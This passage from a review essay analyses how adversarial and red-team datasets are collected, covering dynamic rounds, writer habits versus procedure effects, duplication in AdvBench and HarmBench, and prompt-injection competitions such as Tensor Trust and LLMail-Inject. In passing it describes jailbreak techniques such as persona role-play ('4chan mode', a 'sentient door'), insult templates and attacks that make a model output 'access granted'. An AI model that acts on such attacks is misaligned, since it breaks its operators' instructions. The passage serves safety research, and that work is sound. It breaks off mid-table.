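The likely explanation is that the fixed model had already learned the common shortcuts from SNLI and MNLI. A worker who put "nobody" into every false statement would rarely have earned a bonus, even in round 1. The early fall in profanity in Dinan and colleagues' attacks fits this explanation. Any competent model in the loop seems to discourage the crudest patterns from the start, and further rounds do little more to reduce them.

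Updating the model also affected the grammar of the statements, which became steadily more complex from round to round in the updated-model group and stayed about the same in the others. The updated-model group's statements were also the longest and the least alike. Much of the benefit of later rounds may therefore come from harder examples that teach the model more about the task, which is valuable whether or not the writers' habits disappear. Unlike Geva and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues did not check whether a model could still tell their writers apart, so their experiment can't show what happened to individual habits.

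The measure of shortcuts is also imperfect. With hundreds of statements about each paragraph, a model could learn from the statements alone that Michael Faraday was born in Newington. It would then classify new statements about his birth correctly without learning a shortcut in anyone's wording. This would raise the score for all three groups by an amount that can't be determined.

Some of the advantage was also specific to the model the workers had attacked. When Wallace and colleagues trained a large version of ALBERT on the same data, it scored 83.1% with the ordinary statements, 84.6% with the fixed-model ones and 85.8% with the updated-model ones. The order was the same, but the model trained on the updated-model data made only 16% fewer errors than the one trained on the ordinary data. Developers replace their models often, so the benefit they get from old attacks may be closer to this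 smaller figure.

More worryingly, the gain did not extend beyond the ten paragraphs. All three final models scored about the same as the model they had started from on MNLI and on HANS, which tests whether a model labels a statement true just because it repeats the passage's words. The updated-model data had weakened this link between repetition and truth, from 54.2% to 47.3%, but training on it made no difference on HANS. Wallace and colleagues had hoped that many rounds would overcome the result of a randomised question-answering study, in which one round of adversarial data helped only on adversarial tests, but their gain carried over only to new writers working from the same paragraphs.

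Wallace and colleagues suggest that the same process with many more paragraphs would produce more general robustness. This is plausible, but the model improved quickly enough for workers to notice because the study used only ten paragraphs. A chatbot has to handle requests on every subject, and 550 attacks a round would be spread very thinly across them. Statements written against the updated model also cost about twice as much each as ordinary ones, although Wallace and colleagues still consider them better value.

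### Why old tricks can come back

Retraining on new attacks could also make a model forget how to handle old ones, so writers could return to tricks that had stopped working. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyzes how much improvement repeated rounds can guarantee.

They generously assume that writers find all of the current model's errors, that a perfect classifier exists, and that training always brings the error on the current data down to ε or less. Each new model trains on an equal mixture of the original data and every earlier set of errors. At the end, the models from all the rounds vote on each text.

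If ε is zero, no model repeats an earlier model's mistake. At most one of the three models is then wrong about any text, so the vote is always right.

If ε is above zero, the first model is wrong on at most ε of the texts, provided the original data resemble the texts that matter. Half of the second model's data consists of the first model's errors. Since its error on the whole mixture is at most ε, it can fail on at most 2ε of either half, so both models are wrong on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of all texts. The third model's data has three equal parts, and it can fail on at most 3ε of each. It therefore shares at most 3ε² of its errors with the first model and 3ε × 2ε = 6ε² with the second. The vote goes wrong only where at least two models do, which happens on at most

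2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε²

of the texts. With ε at 5%, that is 2.75%.

Further rounds improve this guarantee by at most a constant factor. Shirali and colleagues construct a sequence of models that all get the same small core of texts wrong, and each model also gets a different, much larger region wrong. The core makes up ε/2 of each model's errors, so every new model can miss it and still stay within its allowed error. Each old region becomes a smaller part of the data with each round. After 2/ε rounds, a model can get an entire old region wrong again, and from then on the old models can recur forever. The error never falls below ε²/8, however the votes are weighted. With ε at 5%, the recurrence begins after 40 rounds and the core is about 0.03% of the texts.

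The marker phrase could return in the same way. If nobody uses it after the first round, it appears in only 3.7% of the collected attacks after 20 rounds. This dilution was supposed to make the filter depend less on the phrase, but a filter that is allowed to miss 5% of attacks could stop catching it altogether. Writers could then start using the phrase again.

This is a worst case, and a real model would probably keep using such an easy clue. Shirali and colleagues simulated rounds on SNLI and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, to see how often they stall in practice. They did this by giving more weight to the examples that each model got wrong. The error levelled off above zero, even though a perfect score was possible, and runs that began badly tended to stay bad. But the models were tiny, with at most 120,000 parameters, and nobody wrote new examples. The simulations therefore test whether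 models forget, but they leave out human inventiveness, which this view depends on.

Dinan and colleagues' results show a faint sign of forgetting. The model trained on one round of attacks caught 22 of the 100 offensive test messages from round 3, while the model trained on two rounds caught none. But workers in round 3 had to fool the two-round model and never faced the one-round model, so almost any other model might have caught a few. The final model, trained on all three rounds, did about as well on the older attacks as the two-round model had.

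Wrong labels are a more practical concern. Shirali and colleagues prove that if some texts have random labels, the rounds will concentrate on them, because no model can learn to predict those labels. Suppose 10% of texts have random labels and ε is 1%. The first model is wrong on half of the random ones, or 5% of all texts, and on about another 1% of all texts. So more than 80% of the errors that writers report are not real errors, and nearly half of the data for the second model consists of randomly labelled texts.

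Safety data are vulnerable to this because their labels are noisy. As Vidgen and colleagues' annotators wrote subtler entries, their agreement fell from 0.82 in round 2 to 0.55 in round 3 and 0.52 in round 4, where 1 is perfect agreement. Checking helps, but it means discarding many examples. Wallace and colleagues discarded 37% of the statements that workers wrote against the updated model, compared with 30% of the ordinary ones.

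### The argument applied to current models

AI developers still rely on this reasoning, though they increasingly use models as the attackers. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trains against a changing group of defending models, so that it has to find new attacks as the defenders improve. Its first author, Eric Wallace, also led the 20-round experiment. Wallace and colleagues warn that models quickly overfit to the attack patterns in limited datasets, including those from human red-teamers.

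*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed and updated targets using models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. An attacker that trained against a fixed defender ended up repeating a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, whatever request it started from. When the defender trained alongside it, the attacks were 17.8% more diverse. This supports the argument more clearly than the human experiment did, where people used nearly as wide a vocabulary against the fixed model as against the updated one.

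However, an improving opponent does not guarantee varied attacks. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports that training attacker and defender together with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, tends to make the attacks less diverse, which may leave the defender weaker against unfamiliar ones. In *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026), ten rounds of training with a fixed store of attack strategies already made a filter for AI agents more robust. Updating the store cut successful attacks by a further 24% on familiar kinds of task, but the filter also blocked slightly more harmless requests.

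## The view that the collection procedure matters more than the individual writer

On a third view, the collection procedure shapes adversarial data more than writers' personal habits do, so recruiting more writers won't remove the patterns it creates. Wallace and colleagues, for example, had 121 workers attack the same updated model, with the same instructions and the same kind of bonus. Anything those conditions encouraged could appear in all 121 workers' writing, and would probably have appeared in another worker's too.

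Some arithmetic shows when this would be true. Suppose the procedure makes a pattern more common in everyone's writing by a percentage points, and individual writers differ from one another by about s points (one standard deviation). With N equally productive writers, the pattern's frequency in the dataset will exceed its natural frequency by about

a ± s/√N

If a is 10 and s is 20, four writers give 10 ± 10, so personal habits matter as much as the procedure. A hundred writers give 10 ± 2, because a larger pool shrinks the personal part but not the procedure's 10 points. The view is therefore most plausible for large pools that share the work evenly, and less plausible for a dataset like CommonsenseQA, which a few people dominated.

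### The same people write differently for different tasks

The story cloze task tests common sense by giving a model the first four sentences of a story and two possible endings. Its designers had the same crowdworker write both the right ending and the wrong one, so that differences in style between authors could not reveal the answer.

Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, found that the style of story endings helped reveal which ones were right. They trained a simple classifier on the endings' length, word sequences and character sequences, without showing it the stories. It picked the right ending 72.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and came within 2.3 points of the best published system. Workers used more negative words, such as "hates", in wrong endings, and more pronouns and exclamation marks in right ones.

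The simplest explanation for the classifier's success is that being asked for a bad ending changes how people write. A habit that someone carries into all their writing can't explain it, because the habit would appear equally often in that person's right and wrong endings. The design doesn't rule out personal ways of writing a wrong ending, which could help the classifier if the same prolific workers wrote both the training and the test endings. People's writing could change in the same way when a developer asks them for harmful prompts.

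Examples in the instructions can have a similar effect. *Don't Blame the Annotator* compared the instructions for 14 datasets, mostly for question answering, with the questions workers wrote. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions followed a single pattern, as did about 60% of the collected questions. In one dataset about how long events last, all three examples began with "how long", and so did 88% of the questions.

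To test whether people would write "how long" anyway, since it is the obvious way to ask about duration, the researchers asked graduate students to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without the examples. On one task, "how long" appeared in 68% of the questions written with examples and 38% of those written without. On the other, "What is the name" appeared in 32% and 8%. The examples seem to have added about 30 and 24 percentage points, though these figures are rough because there were only ten participants.

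This pattern affected what models learned, though the effect was sometimes smaller in larger models. When the researchers trained T5, a language model from Google, only on questions that followed the pattern, it scored lower on questions that didn't. Across the six datasets on which they tested two sizes of T5, the gap averaged 8.6 points for the version with 220 million parameters and 4.4 for the one with 770 million. Training on all the questions reduced the gaps to 5.2 and 1.4. But for BART, another model they tested, size made almost no difference to the gap that remained after training on all the questions.

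### A randomised experiment

The best evidence that the procedure matters comes from Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned 741 Mechanical Turk workers to three groups. Two groups wrote questions to fool a small language model, either BERT or the similar ELECTRA, and the third wrote them without a model.

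Each worker read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article and wrote five questions that the passage answered. All three groups drew on the same 10,000 passages and earned the same base pay of 75 cents for five questions. Workers who were trying to fool a model also earned 15 cents for each question it got wrong, so they could double their pay. Workers were randomly assigned to groups, so any systematic difference between the groups' questions came from the procedure. The experiment can't separate the effects of the bonus, the wording of the task and the model's feedback, because they changed together.

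Kaushik and colleagues built three training sets from the passages on which at least one question had fooled the model. The first set contained the questions that fooled it. The second contained the same number of questions per passage, drawn at random from everything the adversarial group had written about that passage, and the third contained the same number from the group that wrote without a model. With BERT as the target, each set had about 11,300 training questions.

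Training on adversarial questions improved RoBERTa's performance on other adversarial questions. Kaushik and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 23,100 existing questions plus either questions that had fooled BERT or the ordinary questions. They tested both versions on questions from *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) that had fooled RoBERTa, BERT or BiDAF, an older and weaker model. The version trained on adversarial questions had a higher rate of exactly correct answers, by 9.1 points on the questions written against RoBERTa, 9.3 on those against BERT and 6.2 on those against BiDAF.

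Results on twelve outside datasets, whose subjects range from biomedicine to school textbooks, were mostly the opposite. BERT did significantly better on nine of them after training on ordinary questions than after training on successful attacks. On the biomedical dataset, BioASQ, it answered 35.1% exactly right after ordinary training and 23.5% after training on attacks. The averages over all twelve datasets show the same order for every model:

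| Exactly correct answers, average of twelve datasets | Successful attacks | Random sample of attacks | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 23.4% | 30.2% | 33.2% |
| ELECTRA | 29.5% | 34.5% | 35.9% |
| RoBERTa | 38.0% | 42.6% | 43.9% |
| BERT, with the 23,100 existing questions added | 29.3% | 33.6% | 35.4% |
| RoBERTa, with the existing questions added | 42.2% | 47.0% | 47.7% |

These rows all use attacks on BERT. DROP, a dataset that often requires arithmetic or comparisons, was an exception to the pattern. RoBERTa scored 34.1% on it after training on successful attacks and 24.4% after training on ordinary questions. DROP's question writers also had to fool a model, so this exception supports the view, because different people working under similar procedures seem to have written similar questions.

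### Why the failed attacks were worth keeping

Kaushik and colleagues suggest that trying to fool a model affects the data more than succeeding does. Their results on other attacks fit this, since training on the random sample, which included many failures, helped about as much as training on the successes alone. On the outside datasets, however, discarding the failures caused most of the drop in scores. BERT averaged 9.8 points lower when trained on successful attacks than when trained on ordinary questions, and restoring the failures recovered 6.8 of those points. Only the remaining 3 points came from what people wrote when trying to fool a model.

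The questions themselves suggest why. In the held-out questions for BERT, those beginning with "when" made up 13% of what the group without a model wrote, 9% of the random sample of attacks and 4% of the successful attacks. "Who" questions fell from 19% to 16% and then 14%, while "what" questions rose from 37% to 44% and then 52%. BERT was probably good at finding dates and names, so workers who wanted the bonus asked about them less often. Keeping only the successes then removed many of the date questions they did write. For any type of question,

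share among successes = share among all attacks × (that type's success rate / overall success rate)

The fall from 9% to 4% implies that "when" questions fooled BERT about half as often as the average question. Training a model only on questions that fooled BERT therefore gives it few examples about dates, even though other people still ask about them.

Some questions also fool a model only because of quirks that arose by chance in its training. *Beat the AI* kept only questions that fooled the model, then retrained each model on its original data with a different random seed. On held-out questions that had fooled their original versions, the retrained BERT gave exactly the right answer 20% of the time and the retrained RoBERTa 16%.

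Bad labels are another likely cause. Shirali and colleagues' theory predicts that they will collect among the examples that fool the model. Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check about a fifth of the questions and discarded all the work of anyone who made too many mistakes, but some errors probably remained.

### How much depends on the target model

*Beat the AI* used the same procedure against each of its three models, so comparing its results shows the effect of changing the target. After training on 10,000 questions, RoBERTa scored as follows on ordinary questions from SQuAD, a large dataset about Wikipedia passages, and on questions written to fool RoBERTa itself. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the words in the model's answer match those in the correct one.

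| Training questions | Score on SQuAD | Score on attacks against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD questions | 82.8 | 22.1 |
| Attacks on BiDAF | 80.0 | 39.9 |
| Attacks on BERT | 75.1 | 38.8 |
| Attacks on RoBERTa | 72.1 | 41.0 |

The stronger the model that writers were trying to fool, the worse RoBERTa did on ordinary questions after training on the questions they wrote. Writers may have to ask stranger questions to fool a better model, or RoBERTa may learn less from questions designed to fool models like itself.

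Each target model also had its own weaknesses. BiDAF was poor at comparisons, so writers could easily fool it with questions that required one. These questions made up 11 of 100 sampled attacks on BiDAF, but only one of 100 on BERT and three of 100 on RoBERTa.

Even so, the second column of scores shows that the choice of target matters less than this view might suggest. RoBERTa handled attacks aimed at it almost as well after training on attacks against BiDAF, a much weaker model, as it did after training on attacks against RoBERTa. Most of what it learned from the BiDAF attacks evidently applied to more than one target.

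People who write attacks also notice the procedure's influence. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe writing 100 questions against a fixed model for a competition. They saw that the model tended to give short answers, so they began asking for things like the "full location" of a television show's plot. They also found that it handled names and dates well. When one of them worked alone, the share of questions that fooled the model rose from none to 44%, 50% and then 61% over four sessions.

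These three language specialists had little in common with anonymous crowdworkers, yet they found the same strengths in their target as Kaushik and colleagues' workers seem to have found in BERT. They also thought many of their successful questions were unnatural and probably of little use in real life. This evidence is anecdotal, and the specialists knew of the earlier research, but it shows how writers can learn new habits from a scoring rule and a fixed target. Those habits would look personal in the finished dataset, even though anyone in the same position might have developed them.

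### A conflicting result

A few months after Kaushik and colleagues' experiment, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) reported in *Models in the Loop* that adversarial data did help in new domains. They too assigned workers at random and paid a bonus for fooling the model. ELECTRA's average score on the twelve outside datasets, again measured by shared words, was 58.8 after training on adversarial questions and 52.0 after training on ordinary ones. The adversarial questions gave the better score on all twelve, though SearchQA and DROP account for over 40% of the total gain.

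The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this.

| | Kaushik and colleagues | *Models in the Loop* |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions per condition | About 11,300 or 14,600 | 2,000 |
| Target model | BERT or ELECTRA, trained on ordinary questions | ELECTRA, already trained on human and synthetic attacks |
| Attacks that fooled the target | Roughly 30% | 1.9% |
| Attacks used for training | Successes only, or a random sample | All valid questions, successful or not |
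| Passages | First 100 words of an article, where at least one question had fooled the target | Longer Wikipedia passages, chosen without regard to the target |
| Reported scores | Average of ten training runs | One score per condition |

Only about 37 of the 2,000 adversarial questions in *Models in the Loop* fooled the target model. Its training set is therefore much closer to Kaushik and colleagues' random sample, which was only slightly worse than ordinary data, than to their set of successes. Wallace and colleagues also trained on statements that failed to fool the model, and they too found a benefit. The studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest, and adversarial data seems to do the most harm when developers keep only the examples that fooled the model.

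This doesn't explain why *Models in the Loop* found a clear gain while Kaushik and colleagues found a small loss. One possible reason is the size of the training sets. Bartolo and colleagues note that adversarial data tends to help most when there is little of it, probably because the questions are more varied. Another possible reason is the strength of the target model. Workers who almost never fool it can't learn which trick works, so they may write harder questions of every kind instead of exploiting one weakness. No one has varied these conditions one at a time, and with a single score per condition, some of the gain could be luck.

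### Mixing attacks with ordinary data

Adding ordinary data is the usual way to limit the loss of accuracy on ordinary questions that training on adversarial data can cause. When *Beat the AI* added 10,000 questions written to fool RoBERTa to all 87,599 SQuAD training questions, RoBERTa's score on SQuAD stayed about the same (86.5, compared with 86.3 without the added questions). Its score on questions written to fool RoBERTa rose from 26.7 to 45.9. Kiela and colleagues recommend training on such a mixture and suggest that the ordinary part preferably be text that people wrote for their own purposes.

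A mixture protects performance on the kind of data a developer adds, which isn't necessarily the kind users will send. In Kaushik and colleagues' experiment, adding existing questions reduced BERT's average loss on the outside datasets from 9.8 points to 6.1. RoBERTa averaged 46.6% on those datasets when trained on the existing questions alone. Adding the successful attacks lowered this to 42.2%, while adding the random sample raised it slightly to 47.0%. The proportions may matter, since this mixture had about two existing questions for every attack and the one in *Beat the AI* had nearly nine.

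Adding ordinary prompts to a prompt classifier's training data could strengthen the link between a red-teamer's style and the malicious label, because nearly all ordinary prompts are benign. This problem does not arise in question answering. To prevent it in safety classifiers, the training data would also need harmless prompts written under the same instructions the attackers received, and harmful prompts written in everyday language.

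Developers can also change the procedure. *Dynabench*'s sentiment project gave some workers a sentence from a real review to edit and asked others to write from scratch. Kiela and colleagues report that the edited sentences were more linguistically diverse, and Kaushik and colleagues also recommend editing for question answering. Using several target models at once gives workers less reason to exploit one model's quirks. *Don't Blame the Annotator* suggests showing each worker a different random sample of examples from a growing collection. Workers would still imitate their examples, but they wouldn't all see the same ones, so a larger pool could average out the resulting patterns.

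### Telling an artifact from a habit

A researcher can tell whether the procedure or the person produced a pattern only if the same people write under more than one procedure. Suppose two red-teamers each write attacks under two sets of instructions. If a marker phrase appears in 60% of both people's attacks under the first set and 10% under the second, it is an artifact of the instructions. If one person uses it in 60% of attacks under either set and the other in 10%, it is the first person's habit. If it appears in 60% of one person's attacks under the first set and is rare everywhere else, the instructions brought out a personal response, and either changing the instructions or removing the person would get rid of it.

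This shows where a pattern comes from, but not whether a model relies on it. For that, the researcher would train a model on some of the writers under one procedure and test it on four sets of attacks:

| | Same procedure as in training | New procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Writers from the training data | Baseline | Lower if the model learned artifacts |
| New writers | Lower if the model learned habits | Lower in either case |

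Author-disjoint tests don't cover the right-hand column, and leave-one-dataset-out tests usually cover only the bottom right cell. Some attacks may also be harder than others, so the researcher should repeat Geva and colleagues' control for difficulty.

Geva and colleagues tested the effect of new writers, and Kaushik and colleagues tested the effect of a new procedure, but they used different datasets, so comparing their results can't show which effect is larger. The evidence shows that the procedure matters even with hundreds of writers, but not that it matters more than the individual writer. A developer could compare the two effects by giving each of its existing red-teamers two sets of instructions and recording who wrote each example.

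## Whether red-team datasets come from few writers and repeat themselves

Ganguli and colleagues report that about 50 of the 324 workers wrote about 80% of the 38,961 attacks in the red-team dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. The dataset identifies each attack's writer by number, so anyone can check how evenly the work was shared.

That comes to roughly 620 attacks for each of the 50 and 28 for each of the others. By the measure used earlier for question-answering datasets, 1 / Σ w², the 324 workers are equivalent to at most about 77 equally productive ones, and fewer if the number of attacks also varied a lot among the 50. The upper limits for CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA were only about ten and twelve, so Anthropic's pool may well be broader than theirs.

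These workers also influenced what counted as harmful, because Ganguli and colleagues trained their preference model on the workers' choices between replies in 17,739 attacks on a single assistant. If the same 50 people made most of those attacks too, the preference model learned mostly from their judgement.

### Templates and pay

Some workers used a template, "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y". Twenty groups of people and 26 letters would yield 520 attacks with no further thought. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to the pay, since workers on Mechanical Turk received a fixed fee per set of conversations and earned more per hour if they finished sooner. Workers could easily complete two sets an hour, which paid $15 to $19. A template that cut the time to ten minutes a set would have raised their hourly earnings to between $45 and $57.

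The fee is probably not the whole explanation, because the hate-speech annotators on *Dynabench* earned an hourly wage and still relied on templates until the researchers banned templates. Anthropic's data would allow a rough check, because they mark the attacks written by 17 workers hired through another platform, Upwork, at $20 an hour. If those workers repeated themselves much less than the others, the fee would look more important, but the result would be tentative because the group is small and may differ from the rest in other ways.

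Templates can be partly a writer's habit and partly an artifact of the fee. A writer may choose a particular sentence because they like it, but the fee is what tempts them to use a template at all. Ganguli and colleagues report that many of the template attacks are redundant, but they don't say how many attacks came from templates.

### Differences between workers

Ganguli and colleagues wanted to compare how easily people could attack different models, and they worried that the results might depend on who had attacked which one. They therefore fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each worker a separate starting level. In simplified form,

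score = uᵢ + a × (harmlessness of the worker's stated plan) + b × (hiring platform) + (effect of the target model)

The score is either the worker's own rating of the attack or the lowest harmlessness score of any reply in the conversation. The term uᵢ is the starting level for worker i. Some workers were clearly better than others at getting harmful replies, but allowing for this did not change the conclusions about which models were hardest to attack.

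This analysis can't reveal author habits because uᵢ measures how well a worker's attacks succeeded, not their wording. Two workers with the same uᵢ could write in completely different styles.

The demographic survey is also of limited use here. Only 115 of the workers Anthropic hired completed it, of whom 94 were white, ten were Black and one was Hispanic. None was under 25, and about two thirds had a degree, compared with a third of Americans. Because the answers were anonymous, researchers cannot link them to attacks or find out how many of the 50 most prolific workers replied. One worker may have written twenty times as much as another, so the demographic make-up of the dataset could be very different from that of the survey respondents.

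The evidence of what the pool missed is clearer. In informal tests, Anthropic staff found that they could get harmful replies by asking a model to play a malevolent character, for instance by entering "4chan mode". Ganguli and colleagues say this type of attack is absent from the dataset. They also saw no requests for malicious code, although the models had trained partly on Python. They suggest that more domain experts, or instructions that mentioned code, might have produced some. The gaps could therefore come from who the workers were or from what they were told, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

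### Near-copies in the standard test sets

Researchers who test new attacks and defences often use much smaller collections. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) write in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that the common ones contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, mostly short, in English and limited to a single message. They also describe the prompts as highly repetitive in structure.

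In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026), of the data-labelling company Labelbox, measured this repetition in AdvBench and HarmBench, two of the most widely used red-team datasets. They compared each prompt with every other in the same dataset and counted it as a duplicate if it was similar enough to at least one of them. For comparison, they ran the same test on equally large samples from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

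| | AdvBench | Matched maths problems | HarmBench | Matched maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique at a similarity threshold of 0.85 | About 11% | Nearly 94% | 84% | 96.5% |
| Threshold needed for 85% to be unique | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Over 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts had a near-duplicate in the dataset at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and over 11% had one at 0.99. HarmBench had much less duplication, but at a threshold of 0.85 it still had more than four times as much as the maths sample.

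At the 0.85 threshold, about 57 AdvBench prompts (11%) are unique, and the other 463 fall into groups of two or more near-copies. Those 463 aren't all redundant, because each group still contributes one request. AdvBench therefore contains at most about 290 distinct requests, and could contain far fewer if the groups are large. The comparison with maths problems also favours the maths problems in one respect, because each tells a short story with its own names and numbers, whereas two one-line instructions that both begin "Write a tutorial on how to" are bound to look alike.

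Repetition makes test results less precise than they seem. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 58%. That range assumes each prompt is an independent test, but a model that refuses one of two near-copies will usually refuse the other, so the real uncertainty is greater.

Golchin and Wetter also counted the most common words and phrases in the two datasets combined and found an unusual number of alarming ones. Some are alarming in themselves, such as "steal sensitive information" and "commit identity theft". Others, such as "without getting caught", consist of ordinary words that sound suspicious together. They argue that even unskilled attackers rarely incriminate themselves like this, and they report that models refuse far less often once such phrases are removed. But word counts from test sets can't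 establish how real attackers write. Because the counts combine both datasets, they also don't show how much of the pattern comes from AdvBench alone.

### A language model drafted AdvBench

A language model generated AdvBench's prompts, so their repetition does not simply reflect the habits of a few human writers. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced the dataset, describes the process in its appendix. The researchers wrote 50 harmful requests. They then repeatedly showed five of these, chosen at random, to Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, a model without the usual safety training, and asked it for ten more.

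If the model wrote all 520 prompts and the researchers discarded none, it wrote them in 52 batches of ten, and each of the 50 requests served as an example about five times. All ten prompts in a batch followed the same five examples, so this method was likely to produce near-copies no matter who wrote the examples.

Later descriptions of AdvBench's origin differ. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), a comparison of filters for malicious prompts, also attributes the prompts to the uncensored model. But *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of malicious-code datasets, calls them "hand-curated by the authors". Both descriptions could be true if the researchers selected prompts from the model's output, but "hand-curated" could easily lead a reader to think people wrote them.

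AdvBench's repetition therefore shows at most how a model can multiply a few people's examples, not how human red-teamers write. If "without getting caught" appeared in several of the 50 original requests, the model may have copied a human habit into dozens of prompts, but if it appeared in none, the model introduced the phrase. Comparing the original requests with the finished dataset would show which happened.

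HarmBench's milder duplication isn't clear evidence about human writers either, because Alvarado Garcia and colleagues list the dataset as a collaboration between people and language models. Of the datasets discussed so far in this section, only Anthropic's consists of attacks that people wrote themselves, and the main evidence that it is repetitive is its creators' remark about templates.

### What people who build and reuse datasets say

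Practitioners have noticed the same problems. One of the 22 people whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed said that many AdvBench prompts differ only superficially. Another, who had worked with BeaverTails, found that most of its sentences reworded the same action, although the collection of about 30,000 questions and answers covers more than 100 harmful actions. Several interviewees also distinguished between covering many topics and writing varied prompts; a dataset can include every category of harm even if most of its sentences differ by only a few words.

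This repetition spreads when researchers reuse prompts from existing datasets. Two interviewees had taken harmful instructions from AdvBench to build new attacks. Another chose an existing dataset because earlier papers had used it, which made comparisons fair. When Alvarado Garcia and colleagues searched the data-sharing site Hugging Face for red-teaming datasets, they stopped after 100 results because the later ones contained many copies of the earlier ones. A developer who combines several public datasets to include more writers may get the same prompts several times. This also weakens leave-one-dataset-out tests, since the omitted dataset may share prompts with those that remain.

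The people who make these datasets are also a narrow group. All 22 interviewees had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. None had red-teamed language models with experts from outside computer science. One, whose team was writing prompts about social stigmas, kept only those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Choices like this can narrow a dataset before red-teamers start writing.

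These are recollections from a small group of volunteers, not measurements. Only three of the 16 people the researchers invited from industry agreed to take part, so the interviews provide little evidence about large AI companies' private datasets.

Interviewees who collected attacks from real conversations with models were more positive about the variety in their data. They attributed this variety to the range of people and tasks, and to the creativity of people trying to get around safeguards. But one, who ran public challenges, warned, "You can never say this is representative", because new exploits keep appearing.

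### Open competitions

Public competitions let anyone write attacks, which should bring in more people than a research team could hire. The largest competitions are about prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that makes a model ignore its instructions. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such competitions with test sets that researchers assemble from templates. BIPIA, for example, has about 35,000 test cases built from only 50 attack templates, and WASP, a test for AI agents that use the web, has 84 cases from two.

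In one competition, participants wrote emails to trick an AI assistant into sending an unauthorised message. The organisers offered prizes and published a leaderboard. Over two phases, 839 people in about 400 teams made 461,640 submissions.

*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) collected attacks through an online game instead. Each player wrote instructions for a language model that guarded a virtual bank account, and other players tried to make the model output "access granted". The first release contained 126,808 attacks, of which 69,906 were distinct. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed a later, larger release.

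| | Anthropic, 2022 | Tensor Trust, later release | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who wrote attacks | 324 | 3,244 | 839 |
| Attacks | 38,961 | 415,644 | 461,640 |
| Average per person | 120 | 128 | 550 |
| Distinct texts as a share of all submissions | Not reported | 48% | 45% |
| Writer ID in the released data | Person | Player account | Team |

The Tensor Trust row for distinct texts also includes about 148,000 practice attempts, which the row for attacks leaves out. HackAPrompt, a 2023 competition in which people tried to make a model output a sentence such as "I have been PWNED", was larger. Abdelnabi and colleagues put it at over 600,000 attacks, and Chen and colleagues write that such competitions attract thousands of participants. If that holds for HackAPrompt, each participant would have made at most about 300 attacks on average.

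So open entry brought in more people, but they also wrote at least as much per person, on average, as Anthropic's workers. These averages don't show how evenly people shared the work. Results from LLMail-Inject suggest that some teams did far more than others. Against a text classifier, the teams that eventually succeeded needed an average of 89 submissions before their first success, with a spread of 426. If that spread is a standard deviation, at least one team must have needed over 2,000. Abdelnabi and colleagues attribute the dataset's diversity to its 839 participants, but if those people contributed very unequally, the dataset could be no more diverse than one written by far fewer people who contributed equally.

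Exact repeats are a poor sign of a lack of variety in these competitions, because participants had reason to reuse attacks. In LLMail-Inject, they could try the same email against dozens of combinations of model, defence and inbox, and Tensor Trust players could use one attack on many accounts. Grouping similar texts is more informative. When Abdelnabi and colleagues sorted the 208,095 distinct emails into 500 clusters, the 20 largest held between 1,000 and 3,000 each, together making up between 10% and 29% of the total. A second method, which leaves unusual texts ungrouped, put 45% of the emails in no cluster. That suggests considerable variety in wording, although the clusters don't show how many teams wrote the emails in them.

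In the competitions, the attackers' goals varied much less than their wording. Every successful attack in Tensor Trust made the model output the same two words, either directly or after the attacker extracted an access code, and nearly all of those in LLMail-Inject had to produce the same short email. Anthropic's workers, by contrast, chose their own topics, from insults to animal abuse. We can therefore learn from the competitions about the range of techniques people invent, but very little about the range of harmful things they might ask for.

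### How attacks spread between players

A larger pool of writers adds less variety if they copy each other. Tensor Trust encouraged copying by showing players the full text of every attack on their account. Toyer and colleagues describe strategies going "viral". Most players began by asking the model for access. Many then adopted a role-play in which the model becomes a sentient door, and later began using a rare word that the model handled strangely. Top-ranked players also reused attacks against weaker accounts, so the designers added restrictions, such as a ban on vowels, on attacks against lower-ranked accounts.

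Chen and colleagues used the player IDs to trace this copying. Within a week, players reused 10% of the attacks that had broken their own defence, 0.7% of those that had failed against it, and 0.03% of similar attacks that were circulating at the time but had never reached them. About two thirds of the reused attacks matched the original character for character.

They also sorted all 271,378 distinct texts into 121,226 families of near-copies. Someone who didn't know the study's purpose checked 130 pairs from within families and judged every pair to be edited copies. The same person judged 30 pairs that the sorting had only narrowly kept apart to be edited copies too, so the true number of independent attacks is probably lower than 121,226.

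Copying was much more common among attacks that worked. Chen and colleagues examined 300,092 attacks, leaving out very short ones and those that contained the access code:

| Where the attacker's text came from | Share of attacks | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|
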